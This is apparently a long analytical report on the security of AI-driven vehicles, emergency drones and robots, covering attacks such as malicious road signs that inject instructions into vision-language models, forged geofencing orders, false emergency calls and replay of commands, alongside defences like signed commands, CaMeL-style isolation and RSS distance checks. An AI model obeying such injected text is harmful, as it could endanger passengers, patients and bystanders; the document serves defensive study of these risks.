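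R is the number of injury crashes per million miles, and R₀ is the number from ordinary causes. λ is the number of attacks per million miles, and h is the average number of injury crashes per attack. If almost nobody attacks the cars, λ is close to zero and R is almost equal to R₀, whatever h is. A car that crashed in one in a thousand attacks would have almost the same crash record as a car that crashed in half of them.

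The number of attacks can also change suddenly. An accident record for Unitree's walking robots would not have shown the UniPwn flaw the day before researchers disclosed it. The disclosure then taught people how to attack the same robots.

Driving more miles without a successful attack does not show that future attacks will be rare. If nobody had successfully attacked a Waymo car during its 271.3 million driverless miles, the usual statistical rule for events that have not yet happened would put the rate below about one per 90 million miles, with 95% confidence. But the rule assumes that future miles will resemble past ones, and attackers could change that by publishing a method that works.

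Waymo's driving record offers some evidence about text that nobody designed as an attack. Over the distance recorded, its cars must have passed a great many slogans, misplaced signs and joke T-shirts without often crashing. Deliberate attacks are harder to resist because an attacker can keep adjusting a sign's wording and colours until it works, as CHAI's optimiser did.

Waymo judges whether a car is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence that it prepares before releasing the software. The safety case is separate from Waymo's comparison, which the company does not claim is conclusive.

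The security risk still has to be weighed against a large safety benefit. Waymo's figures imply 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so attackers would have had to cause about that many to cancel the gain. People holding up signs at one junction at a time are unlikely to cause that many. A flaw that let someone send the same bad instruction to every car in a fleet could cause far more crashes before the company stopped them.

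## What a wrong instruction costs in emergency response

In emergency work, a wrong instruction can kill someone without causing a crash. A drone carrying a defibrillator might fly safely to the wrong street, delaying treatment for a patient in cardiac arrest. The chance of surviving a cardiac arrest outside hospital falls by about 7% to 10% for every minute without resuscitation and a shock (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Drone-delivered automated external defibrillators in prehospital emergency care*).

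Emergencies also weaken the safeguards that normally catch mistakes. Maps go out of date within minutes as police close roads, and phone lines and remote staff can be overloaded. Strangers have good reason to give orders, and a machine that accepted orders only from its owner would not move when a paramedic told it to.

Even the location of an emergency may be uncertain. Police1, a news site for police officers, describes a vehicle fire on a motorway near Chula Vista, California, that was hard to locate because reports conflicted. A police drone found the vehicle, and officers pulled out a trapped person just as flames engulfed it. A rule that drones may fly only to the reported position would block some attacks, but that person might have died under such a rule.

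### What emergency services use now

Many American police and fire departments can now send a drone ahead of their crews, a practice called "drone as first responder". By February 2026 more than 1,000 public safety agencies had the federal waivers they needed to automate such flights, according to EFF, a digital rights group, though having a waiver doesn't mean an agency has started flying. Police1 reports that one agency's drones handled more than 1,700 calls in 2024 and arrived first at 72% of them, with an average response time of 70 seconds.

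People direct the drones that police send to emergencies. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for American police forces, describes staff who launch the drones from a command centre, then control and monitor them. There seems to be no public account of a language model choosing where these drones fly, though an agency could use a model to summarise calls or footage without announcing it.

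Walking robots are much rarer. New York's fire department sent one into a collapsed parking garage in 2023, and police in Nottinghamshire have tested a Unitree Go2. Operators normally steer such robots by remote control. Neither service appears to have said that a language model controls its robot.

Defibrillator drones have the best evidence of the three. A Swedish ambulance service made automated drones part of its routine response in an area of about 200,000 people. Nurses at the dispatch centre handled the drones, and no language model appears to have directed the flights. Li and colleagues propose using AI to help recognise cardiac arrests and to send drones and ambulances at the same time, but describe this as a concept that still needs testing.

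Language models have more control in research systems. CloudTrack, the drone search system in the CHAI study, was intended for search and rescue, where its VLM might have to match a description of a missing hiker's clothes.

### What a three-minute detour costs

The Swedish trial had 211 alerts for suspected cardiac arrest. Drones flew to 72 of them, partly because they were not allowed to fly in darkness, in bad weather or without approval from air traffic control. They delivered 58 defibrillators. In the 55 cases with arrival times for both drone and ambulance, the drone arrived first 37 times, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds. In an earlier and smaller Swedish trial, drones completed 11 of 12 deliveries and arrived first 64% of the time, according to *New frontiers for unmanned aerial vehicles in planetary health research*.

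Suppose an attacker changes the address, and the drone loses three minutes before someone corrects it. *Dispatcher nurses' experiences of handling drones equipped with automated external defibrillators* reports that up to 50% to 70% of patients survive if they receive a shock within three to five minutes, compared with 10.8% for all Swedish cases. The table starts from 50% and shows two readings of the "7% to 10% per minute" decline, because medical writers rarely specify whether they mean percentage points or a share of the remaining chance.

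| Extra delay | Survival if each minute costs 7 to 10 percentage points | Survival if each minute removes 7% to 10% of the remaining chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 1 minute | 40–43% | 45–47% |
| 3 minutes | 20–29% | 36–40% |
| 5 minutes | 0–15% | 30–35% |

The three-minute detour therefore lowers this patient's chance of survival by 10 to 30 percentage points. A longer detour would often do little further harm, because the ambulance brings its own defibrillator. As long as the ambulance goes to the right address, a misdirected drone can delay defibrillation only by the time it would have saved over the ambulance.

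That lead depends heavily on location. In a simulation of the Stockholm region that Li and colleagues cite, drones saved 1.5 minutes in the urban cases where they arrived first and 19 minutes in the rural ones, so the same wrong address would do far more harm in the countryside.

The average harm per flight is also much smaller than the table suggests, because most flights do not end in a shock. Of the 37 patients whom a drone reached first, 18 were in cardiac arrest. Bystanders attached the pads to six of them, and the two with a heart rhythm that a shock could treat received one before the ambulance arrived. If all 72 flights had lost three minutes, and both of those patients had started with a 50% chance of survival, the delays would have caused roughly three to eight deaths per thousand flights. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two patients, and no study has yet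 shown that the drones improve survival overall.

Fire crews have no equally precise figure. San Francisco's fire chief said that a fire can double in size in one minute (KALW, 2023). At that rate, a fire would grow about eightfold in three minutes, though many fires grow more slowly.

### Wrong targets and unsafe places

A drone that searches for the wrong target can waste far more time than one that takes a detour, because its flight looks normal. If a VLM rejects the missing hiker because her jacket looks blue in the shade, the drone moves on, and the search team may cross that area off its map and not check it again for hours.

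An attacker could cause this on purpose, as CHAI showed in simulation with a decoy car. In a real search, the police would then follow an innocent driver while the suspect left the area.

A model can also do harm without steering anything, by misdescribing drone footage. According to Police1, Chula Vista's drones have often shown that a reported gun was not a gun, which let officers respond more safely. If a vision-language model described the footage to officers instead, a misleading label on a bag could send them in expecting an armed person. Live video that officers can check for themselves is safer than a written summary alone.

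Other failures bring the machine itself close to people. Defibrillator drones must come close to bystanders to be useful, and in the first published rescue with one, the drone landed about 10 metres from the patient. Unlike delivery drones, they often can't choose an empty car park. CHAI's signs, which drew a simulated drone to a crowded roof, would be more dangerous at an accident, where a crowd has usually gathered.

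Self-driving cars have driven into emergency scenes without being attacked. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, told developers in July that it had documented several such cases, as well as vehicles that failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Woodard (2026) reports in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* that in November a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Police often hold back traffic because there are people or debris on the road ahead.

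### False emergency calls

The easiest way to send an emergency drone to the wrong place may be to make a false emergency call. Most American first-responder drone programmes fly only in response to emergency calls and similar requests, according to MITRE's *Drone as First Responder Programs* (2023). A caller who reports a fake shooting can therefore bring a police drone over a chosen house without tampering with the drone's software. A digital signature on the dispatcher's command would not stop the flight, because the dispatcher really did issue it.

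Dispatchers can't screen out all false calls by waiting for proof, because some patients would die in the meantime. About half of the patients whom Swedish drones reached first were not in cardiac arrest, and nearly all of those calls were presumably honest mistakes. Because the service accepts this error rate, a malicious caller only has to be as convincing as a frightened relative who has misread the symptoms.

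A wrong instruction may harm someone other than its target. While a drone is at a false emergency, its base may have no other drone to send to a real one. Someone planning a burglary could make several false calls to draw a town's drones away to the other side of town.

Drones can also reduce the damage from false calls. A drone that arrives in 70 seconds and shows a quiet street gives the dispatcher a reason to slow the armed officers on their way. This works only if a person looks at the video and is willing to doubt the caller.

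A language model would add a new risk if it processed the call and filled in the destination, because the caller's words would be part of its prompt. Callers can already lie about the emergency, but they might also be able to change the priority or the address of the response.

Machines can raise false alarms too. OECD's *Sleeping Robotaxi Passengers Trigger Emergency Responses and Strain First Responders* (2026) reports nearly 100 welfare checks in Austin after robotaxi passengers fell asleep or stopped responding. The entry is an AI-generated summary, and it is unclear how many of those passengers needed help. An attacker who made many cars report unconscious passengers at once could occupy a city's ambulances.

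### Automated cars in the way of responders

Automated cars have also delayed emergency crews by stopping in the wrong place. There is no public evidence that an attacker or a language model caused any of the cases below, but they show that a car can obstruct crews just by stopping.

In August 2025 an automated vehicle became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, California. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

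A much larger failure followed on December 20, when a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. At least three of them hindered emergency crews, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency staff waited on hold for Waymo for 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo apologised at a public hearing and said that a surge in requests from its cars had slowed its remote staff and its hotline for responders. The company would not tell the city how long its stalled cars had obstructed traffic.

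On March 1, 2026, a gunman in Austin killed three people and injured 15. A Waymo car on its way to pick up a passenger stopped sideways across the road in front of an ambulance. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructs the events from a bystander's video. A police officer scanned a QR code on the car to reach Waymo, got in after about 30 seconds, and took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car to a garage. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and emergency officials told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the delay did not significantly affect patient care.

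Waymo said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* that the car had "identified a road blockage" and begun a U-turn, then yielded when another ambulance appeared. The blockage in Austin was real, but a false closure notice, which is one of the harder signs for a car to reject, might make a car turn around in the same way. An attacker who put one up on the approach to a hospital might delay ambulances without causing a collision.

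After a gas explosion killed three people in Dallas in late May, a deputy constable found an empty Waymo car sideways in a street that fire engines needed. The deputy told it several times to "go forward", but it didn't move. A remote assistant then came on the speaker and, after more than 30 seconds, said the system seemed to have a problem. When the deputy offered to drive the car, the assistant first asked for an agency and badge number. The exchange took about three and a half minutes, according to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026).

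Waymo replied that the car had been making a three-point turn and had yielded to passing traffic, and that the street "remained clear" throughout. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, the deputy told reporters that sirens were approaching and another engine was coming with hoses. Neither account shows that the car delayed an engine.

In its July letter, NHTSA rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases". Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the agency had not opened a formal investigation of the problem by mid-July and that Waymo declined to comment. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that a new California law allows fines of up to $10,000 when a car blocks responders for more than 30 minutes. The Austin and Dallas cars would have been far below that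 limit, but a three-minute delay can determine whether a patient in cardiac arrest survives.

### When a person should confirm a new destination

A person who confirms each change of destination would catch some malicious ones but would also delay the genuine ones. Confirmation saves time on average when

p × q × D > c

Here p is the share of changes that are wrong, q the share of those that the person catches, D the delay a wrong change would cause, and c the time confirmation takes. Suppose a dispatcher needs 15 seconds to confirm a change and catches 80% of wrong ones. With the median Swedish lead of 3 minutes 14 seconds as D, confirmation is worthwhile if more than about 10% of changes are wrong. The threshold is 21% with the simulated urban lead of 1.5 minutes and 1.6% with the rural lead of 19 minutes.

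These thresholds suggest that the source of a change matters more than the change itself. Corrections from the dispatcher's own system are rarely wrong, so asking for a second approval would usually waste time. A change from a sign, a bystander or a model's interpretation of the scene is more likely to be wrong, especially during an attack. The formula counts only lost time, so a new landing site near people deserves a check even when the thresholds would not require one.

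Checking the address often needn't delay the flight. Drones can take off about 10 seconds after dispatch, while ground crews can take up to 90, according to *Advancements in Public First Responder Programs for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. A drone could leave at once while the dispatcher verifies the address. In the first published rescue, the drone delivered the defibrillator 3 minutes 19 seconds after dispatch, which is enough time to ask the caller a short question. If a new address arrives mid-flight, the drone can continue to the original one until someone approves the change.

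Cars that block an ambulance need a different rule, because waiting for approval prolongs the harm. Pulling forward a few metres doesn't change the destination, so the car could do it without a remote assistant if its sensors show that the space is clear. Driving to an address a stranger gives is a bigger step and justifies a check. California's emergency geofencing orders give companies two minutes to send their cars out of an area, according to the California Legislature, and that is enough time for a quick check.

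Any such rule also has to cover times when nobody answers, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. The person who answers can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Austin because a remote assistant incorrectly told it that it could, according to a preliminary federal report described by The Texas Tribune.

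## Deciding whose instructions the machine may obey

The remote assistant who wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus had the authority to give that instruction. The same model may also receive words from a sign held by a stranger who has no such authority. A safer design would fix in advance what each kind of person may change, and check who is giving the instruction wherever it can.

### Who may change what

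California has already set some limits on whose instructions an automated vehicle may obey. The California DMV's 2026 rules, *Order to Adopt*, let a passenger summon a car or enter a destination but give the passenger no role in driving it. A remote assistant may give the car advice or new goals, but steering and braking it remotely is a separate job with its own requirements. Emergency officials may tell the company to stop a car, move it or keep the whole fleet out of an area.

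The table applies the same approach to everyone who might instruct a street machine. Most of the checks in the last column are suggestions rather than current practice.

| Who | What they may change | How the machine could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's remote staff | Task, destination, permission to continue | Signed command from a named staff account |
| Emergency dispatcher | A drone's destination; areas that cars must avoid for a set time | Signed message from the dispatch system |
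| Passenger | Destination and stops; a request to pull over | The account that booked the trip, or a button in the car |
| Road authority | Closures, detours and speed limits | Signed map update |
| Police officer at the scene | Stopping, waiting, moving or taking another road, even against a traffic light | Remote staff check the officer's identity through the car's cameras and voice link |
| Roadworker | Stopping, slowing and proceeding, within the work zone | A signed record of the roadworks, matched to the car's location |
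| Passer-by | Slowing or stopping | None |

Nobody listed in the table may turn off braking for pedestrians. Even the operator's staff need limits, because attackers can steal their passwords. If each account could redirect only one car at a time, a thief could not use a stolen account to send the whole fleet to one address.

### Signed commands

Operators, dispatchers and road authorities send instructions over a network, so they can use digital signatures to prove where a message came from. The sender's software calculates the signature from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks it with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. If someone changes the signed message, such as by replacing an address, the check fails.

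An attacker could still record a genuine order and send it again the next day, which is a replay attack. To prevent this, each message needs a unique number and an expiry time. The receiver should accept message m with signature s only if:

- Verify(K, m, s) is true, where K is the sender's public key;
- no earlier message from that sender had the same number;
- the expiry time has not passed; and
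- the holder of K has permission to order this action.

Under the last condition, a dispatcher could use their key to move cars out of an area but not to unlock a delivery robot. Each sender also needs its own key so the company can cancel a stolen one without cutting off everyone else. Unitree's shared Bluetooth keys gave attackers access to every robot that used them.

Public warning systems face a similar problem. DAS, an alerting company, discusses requiring valid digital signatures on one format of alert in a filing on the US Emergency Alert System (DAS, 2026). It also discusses giving each alert an identifier that stays the same across distribution routes, which would help receivers recognise repeats.

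A signature shows which key authorised an order, not whether the order is sensible, so it does not protect against false emergency calls.

### Emergency geofencing in California

California's emergency geofencing law lets officials order driverless cars away from an area. It took effect on July 1, 2026, as section 38751 of the Vehicle Code. In the text published by FindLaw, the process has four steps:

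1. An official notifies a company that they want to start sending geofencing messages. The company has 30 business days to provide everything the official needs to do so.
2. In an emergency, the official sends the company a location, such as an address, a junction or coordinates, and the length of time that cars should avoid it.
3. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
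4. The order lapses at the end of that time unless an official extends it.

Emergency officials send geofencing messages to the company, not to the cars, so the company can check the sender and each car needs to accept instructions only from its operator. However, the law does not specify how to check. Officials may use "commonly available communication methods", and neither the statute nor the DMV's geofencing clauses require a signature, a password or a call back. The definition of an emergency official includes dispatchers, police and other first responders but "is not limited to" them. A company could issue authentication keys to officials during the 30-day set-up period, but these provisions don't require it to.

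Cities have often used email to tell robotaxi companies about emergencies. Marketplace's *Seattle explores how to keep robotaxis from disrupting emergencies* (2025) reported that dispatchers in San Francisco and Phoenix did this, and a Seattle official called what happened next "a little bit of a black box". Austin's emails ask companies to keep cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour or more, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. Companies may have private ways of checking these messages. If they don't, someone who took over a dispatcher's email account could clear an area of robotaxis.

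A circle with a radius of 1,000 feet covers about 0.29 square kilometres, so one forged order of that size would disrupt a neighbourhood rather than a city. But California's law sets no maximum area, and it limits the duration only by requiring a reasonable assessment of the emergency. Signed messages could have tighter limits. For example, a patrol officer's key might authorise orders only within a 1,000-foot radius and for one hour, and a larger order might need the dispatch centre's key.

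Automatic expiry also limits the damage. Under the DMV's first draft, an area would have stayed off limits until the agency that requested the order cleared it. SFMTA (2025), San Francisco's transport agency, objected that this would burden dispatchers. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the DMV then aligned its rule with the statute. The change probably improved security too, because under the draft a forged order could have lasted until the agency cleared an order it had never sent. An attacker could also have forged the clearance and let cars back into the area around a fire.

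The two-minute deadline leaves little time to call the sender back, but software can check a signature in a fraction of a second. Signature checks would suit a pilot program that Seattle planned to start in late 2025. According to Seattle Department of Transportation's *Seattle keeps emergency scenes clear by alerting smart vehicles of incidents* (2025), the city's emergency dispatch system would send zones to vehicle fleets in a format their software could use directly. Seattle has as many as 800 dispatches a day, or one every 108 seconds on average, so people could not easily check each zone. But a false emergency call could create a zone automatically.

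Some zones do not need an urgent message because officials can arrange them in advance, which leaves time to verify them. An Austin police lieutenant told PERF, a police research organisation, that the city had worked on geofences for hospitals, fire stations, schools and special events.

### Training a model to rank its sources

Even after software has verified a command, a language model may process it alongside untrusted text. Developers can train the model to rank its sources, with the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above text from web pages or images. They give it examples in which sources conflict and reward it for following the higher-ranked one. For a robot, an order might give one address and a shop sign another, and developers would reward the model for following the order.

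This training makes injections harder but does not rule them out. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) points out that fine-tuning a model to resist injections gives no formal guarantee and remains vulnerable to attackers who adapt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to resist injected instructions, yet the image attack in *Repeat-After-Me* still worked on recent models from all three companies.

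No one seems to have published a test of a robot planner trained specifically to rank its sources. The closest evidence is the experiment with printed notes on a robot's table, but it used general-purpose models. A planner trained for the task might resist the notes better.

Ranking also cannot separate genuine signs from malicious ones. If the model ranks all text in view below its other instructions, the vehicle may drive past a real closure notice, but ranking that text higher may lead it to obey a fake one.

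### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, avoids relying on a model to rank its sources. A privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan as a short program. A separate, quarantined model processes untrusted text but cannot use tools, and it returns only the information the plan asks for. Ordinary software then runs the program, labels each value with its source, and checks the labels against a set of policies before each action.

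Suppose a customer writes in a delivery note that the robot should use the side door and then take the parcel to 14 Oak Street. The plan uses the quarantined model only to extract which entrance to use. The instruction about Oak Street cannot add a step, because the model that writes the plan never receives the note. If the quarantined model returns "14 Oak Street" as the entrance, a policy requiring addresses to come from the original order can reject it. The note could still lead the robot to the wrong entrance at the original address.

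*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes injections that give an agent a different task from those that feed it false information while it does the right task. CaMeL blocks the first kind by separating the two models and limits the second with its labels and policies.

False information is the harder problem for a machine with a camera. In the CHAI landing test, the sign falsely labelled a crowded roof as safe. A quarantined VLM asked to choose the safer roof could make the same mistake, and the machine would continue its plan with the wrong answer. A policy against trusting signs wouldn't help much either, because the model's answer doesn't show how much it depended on the writing rather than the rest of the image.

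In AgentDojo, a benchmark of software tasks such as handling email, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed about as many tasks as before, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. CaMeLoT, published in September 2026, adds a check of the whole plan before any step runs. One of its rules requires an agent to confirm a computer's name before disconnecting it if the name came from the quarantined model. A version for street machines could require a dispatcher to confirm a change of destination that came from a note before the machine acts on it.

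This kind of advance check is difficult because CaMeL's plans are written in Python, a flexible language whose code *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises as hard to analyse before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues can do it because CaMeL accepts only a restricted part of Python. Their method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

All these evaluations used software agents, and apparently nobody has published a test of CaMeL on a robot or vehicle. One obstacle is that a street machine gets much of the information it needs along the way. The privileged model could allow for this by including a step such as "if the road is closed, find another" in its plan. A false closure notice could then trigger that step but could not make the machine do anything the plan had not already allowed.

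### Hand signals

Neither method can identify a police officer waving at a car, and some automated cars have had trouble following even genuine signals. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed motorway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that the company was fixing the problems with a software update and that California had banned its cars from motorways earlier that month.

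Other incidents fit the same pattern. The Austin Chronicle reports that after the March shooting in Austin, firefighters described four or five Waymo cars lined up at a junction with ambulances behind them, and that police and firefighters tried to direct the cars by hand. First responders there have complained that automated cars don't understand hand signals. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger says a Waymo car drove through the cones at motorway roadworks and then sped up.

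These problems arose even though Waymo (2024) had announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing company, had validated its First Responder Program against industry best practices. Such validation is therefore weak evidence of how a company's cars will react to an officer in the road.

No public evidence seems to connect these failures to a language model. They still matter for security because the obvious remedy is to make cars obey people in the street more readily, and such cars may also obey an impostor's hand signals. Human drivers have the same weakness, since few would ask someone in a reflective vest for identification. But impostors risk arrest by standing in the road, a risk they could reduce by leaving a sign there and walking away.

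Remote staff could check some of these instructions. California requires each driverless car to have a voice link through which an official can reach a person within 30 seconds. That person must be able to stop the car, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. The statute does not specify how staff should confirm that the speaker is an official. They could look for a uniform and a police car on the cameras, or ask the dispatch centre about a badge number. These checks will matter more if officials gain more power over the cars. Cal Cities' *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) describes a bill, SB 1246, that would require companies to ensure first responders can have a car disabled by hand or remotely.

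### The case against authentication

Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication works only when there is a closed group of trusted people, as with a smart speaker that accepts commands only from members of a household. Public streets and disaster zones have no such group. A car may need to obey a roadworker who started that morning, or a neighbour warning about a fallen power line. They conclude that the machine must instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given its physical state, its surroundings and its mission.

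The objection is strong for people at the scene but much weaker for remote commands. A robotaxi company knows its own staff, and California's set-up step already lets it register dispatchers. Disasters are harder because crews arrive from other cities and phone networks fail, so a genuine official may have no way to prove who they are.

Having the same model judge whether an instruction is appropriate is a weak safeguard, since GPT-4o could recognise a hazard and still follow CHAI's sign. The judgement would have to come from a component that does not rely on the sign's text.

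### Trusting "stop" more than "go"

A partial answer is to accept unverified requests to slow down or stop, but to require proof for requests to proceed or divert. For speed, the rule is

v = min(v₀, vᵤ)

Here v₀ is the speed the planner would choose without the request, and vᵤ is the speed requested by someone the machine cannot verify. If the planner would choose 30 km/h, a roadworker can slow the car to 10 km/h, but a sign with an instruction to drive at 50 km/h has no effect.

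| Unverified instruction | Response under the rule | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Proceed" at an occupied crossing | Ignore it | None, if v₀ is correct |
| "Turn right" | Keep to the route | A genuine detour has to wait for confirmation |
| A QR code ordering a robot to jump at someone | Ignore it | None, if the software applies the rule to codes |
| "Stop" | Stop | Anyone can halt the machine |
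| "Road closed" | Do not enter | A fake notice can block a road |
| A false "police" label on a car | The rule does not apply | A drone may follow the wrong car |

The rule depends on calculating v₀ without the sign's influence. In the CHAI car test, the model gave a single answer based on both the sign and the scene, so there was no separate v₀ to use instead. Engineers could run the planner again with the writing removed from the image, or calculate v₀ with software that uses only lidar and maps. Both would add work, and the first would also need a reliable way to remove the writing.

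An attacker could also combine permitted requests to produce a forbidden result. Fake closure notices on two of a junction's three exits would force a car to take the third, although neither notice told it to divert. This would be harder if the car asked remote staff for help after the second unverified closure, but staff would then get more calls during real roadworks.

Requiring confirmation would also delay cars that receive genuine instructions to proceed. Suppose an officer is waving traffic through a red light, and 40 automated cars arrive in an hour. If each waits 30 seconds for its own confirmation, they will wait 20 minutes in total and hold up everyone behind them. The operator could instead confirm once that the officer is genuine and send the other cars a signed permission for that junction, valid for ten minutes. But if the person who confirmed it was wrong, every car would act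 on the mistake.

The biggest drawback of the rule is that anyone can stop the machine. This adds little risk for a single car, because a person can already stop it by standing in front of it. But a poster can stop every car that passes, possibly somewhere dangerous, with nobody there to arrest. The operator could make unverified stop requests expire after a minute, but a roadworker's "Stop" board may apply for ten, and a car that moved off too early could hit the crew. So someone would have to check the camera images before the car moved, and an attacker with enough posters could keep the remote staff busy all day.

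## Checking a plan before the machine moves

Even if a malicious sign changes the model's answer, an independent check can keep the machine from acting on it. The check is separate software that compares the model's planned action with rules and measurements that the attacker's words should not be able to change. It can reject or replace the action before the machine carries it out.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a van stopped 40 m ahead. Someone has put up a sign with an instruction to proceed, and the car's vision-language model follows it.

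1. The model outputs "proceed".
2. The planner turns this into a path for the next few seconds, at a steady 50 km/h.
3. The check compares the path with the van's position in the lidar data. It calculates that the car would hit the van in 2.9 seconds, and rejects the path.
4. The check replaces the path with one that brakes, although a stopped car can create dangers of its own.

The check never processes the words on the sign, so rewording them doesn't help the attacker. But it works only if the van appears in its data and one of its rules covers the danger.

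Checks differ in how much they rely on language models. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a 2026 survey, describes formal rules that software enforces while the robot runs, simple filters that validate each action, and a second language model that judges the plan, as PROTEA does. A check with no language model is harder to mislead with words, but it catches fewer kinds of mistakes.

### Waymo's validation layer

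In December 2025 Waymo wrote that a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" verifies the trajectories its driving model generates. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision.

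Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. The limits may be fixed, but a trained model seems to help decide whether a trajectory breaks them. That makes the layer harder for outsiders to assess than a short list of rules.

The company does not disclose which traffic laws the layer covers, how often it makes mistakes, whether anyone has tested it against malicious signs, or where it gets its information about the street. In the December description, the part of the model that generates the trajectories also generates "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies heavily on those signals, one error could affect both the path and the check. The check is much stronger if the layer also processes lidar data separately.

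Traffic laws are harder to enforce than collision limits because they have exceptions. A car may have to pass a red light when a police officer waves it through, and Waymo uses its VLM to interpret such hand signals. If the VLM's output can lift a traffic-law limit, someone posing as a police officer might be able to lift it too.

The layer does not seem to catch every illegal movement. Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet in November 2026 after some cars entered closed motorway lanes, presumably with the layer running. A check can reject such a path only if it recognises that the lane is closed, which usually means interpreting cones and signs.

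### A distance rule that ignores language

Some checks need no interpretation of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns common-sense driving rules into mathematics. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. One of their rules is not to hit someone from behind, and it requires a car to keep at least this distance from the car ahead:

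d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v_f² / 2b₂

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front cars are vᵣ and v_f, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at no more than a, and it must then brake at b₁ or harder. The hardest braking it must allow for from the front car is b₂.

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as b₂ allows, while the rear car speeds up before it responds. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers before it stops.

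Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), with a = 2, b₁ = 6 and b₂ = 8 m/s². For a response time of half a second,

d = 6.95 + 0.25 + 18.50 − 12.08 ≈ 13.6 m

| Response time | Distance if the car ahead is also at 50 km/h | Distance if the car ahead has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 13.6 m | 25.7 m |
| 1.5 s | 34.8 m | 46.9 m |

In the van example, a car with a half-second response time could continue until the gap shrank to 25.7 m, when it would have to respond. If it held its speed until it braked, it would stop almost 3 m short of the van. A car with a response time of 1.5 seconds would have to start responding at 46.9 m, so at 40 m it would already be too close under the rule. Waymo says VLMs are too slow for real-time control, and a check that relied on one would need much longer gaps, which is one reason to keep language models out of the check.

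The formula does not depend on the text on signs, so an attacker could defeat it only by falsifying a distance or a speed, or by changing the settings.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car following the rule will never hit the car ahead, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b₂. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a similar proof, which researchers built with a theorem prover (software that checks each logical step). These proofs concern the driving rule, so they don't protect a car whose sensors have missed the van.

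A higher b₂ covers more emergencies but requires longer gaps. If b₂ were infinite, the car would have to treat every moving car ahead as stationary. In the example, it would need a gap of 25.7 m instead of 13.6 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

RSS gives little protection against a malicious "Stop" sign, because it makes the driver behind responsible for keeping a safe distance. A human driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond should leave 34.8 m, or about two and a half seconds of travel, and many drivers leave less. A car could therefore obey the fake sign, comply fully with RSS and still be hit from behind.

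### What rejecting plans costs

A check that prevents collisions can also make a car complete fewer trips successfully. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tested a rule-based check in simulation, applying it to the paths of an existing driving model on ordinary and unusual routes. The check cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of routes completed successfully fell from 63.4% to 60.0%. When the check rejected a path, the car had only a cautious fallback.

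In a separate comparison, a check that braked whenever the car came closer to something than the RSS safe distance lowered the success rate from 63.8% to 55.6%. Rules can also block sensible but unusual moves. For example, a strict rule against leaving the lane would trap a car behind a broken-down lorry.

The researchers added better object detection and a VLM that suggested other manoeuvres, such as reversing or going around an obstacle. This raised success to 83.4%, but it also raised collisions to 0.145 per route, because the car tried to get past obstacles more often. Every suggestion had to pass the same check before the car could use it. This is a good way to use a VLM, because a misled model cannot approve its own dangerous suggestions. The suggestions took seconds, so they are more useful to a car that has already stopped than to one about to crash.

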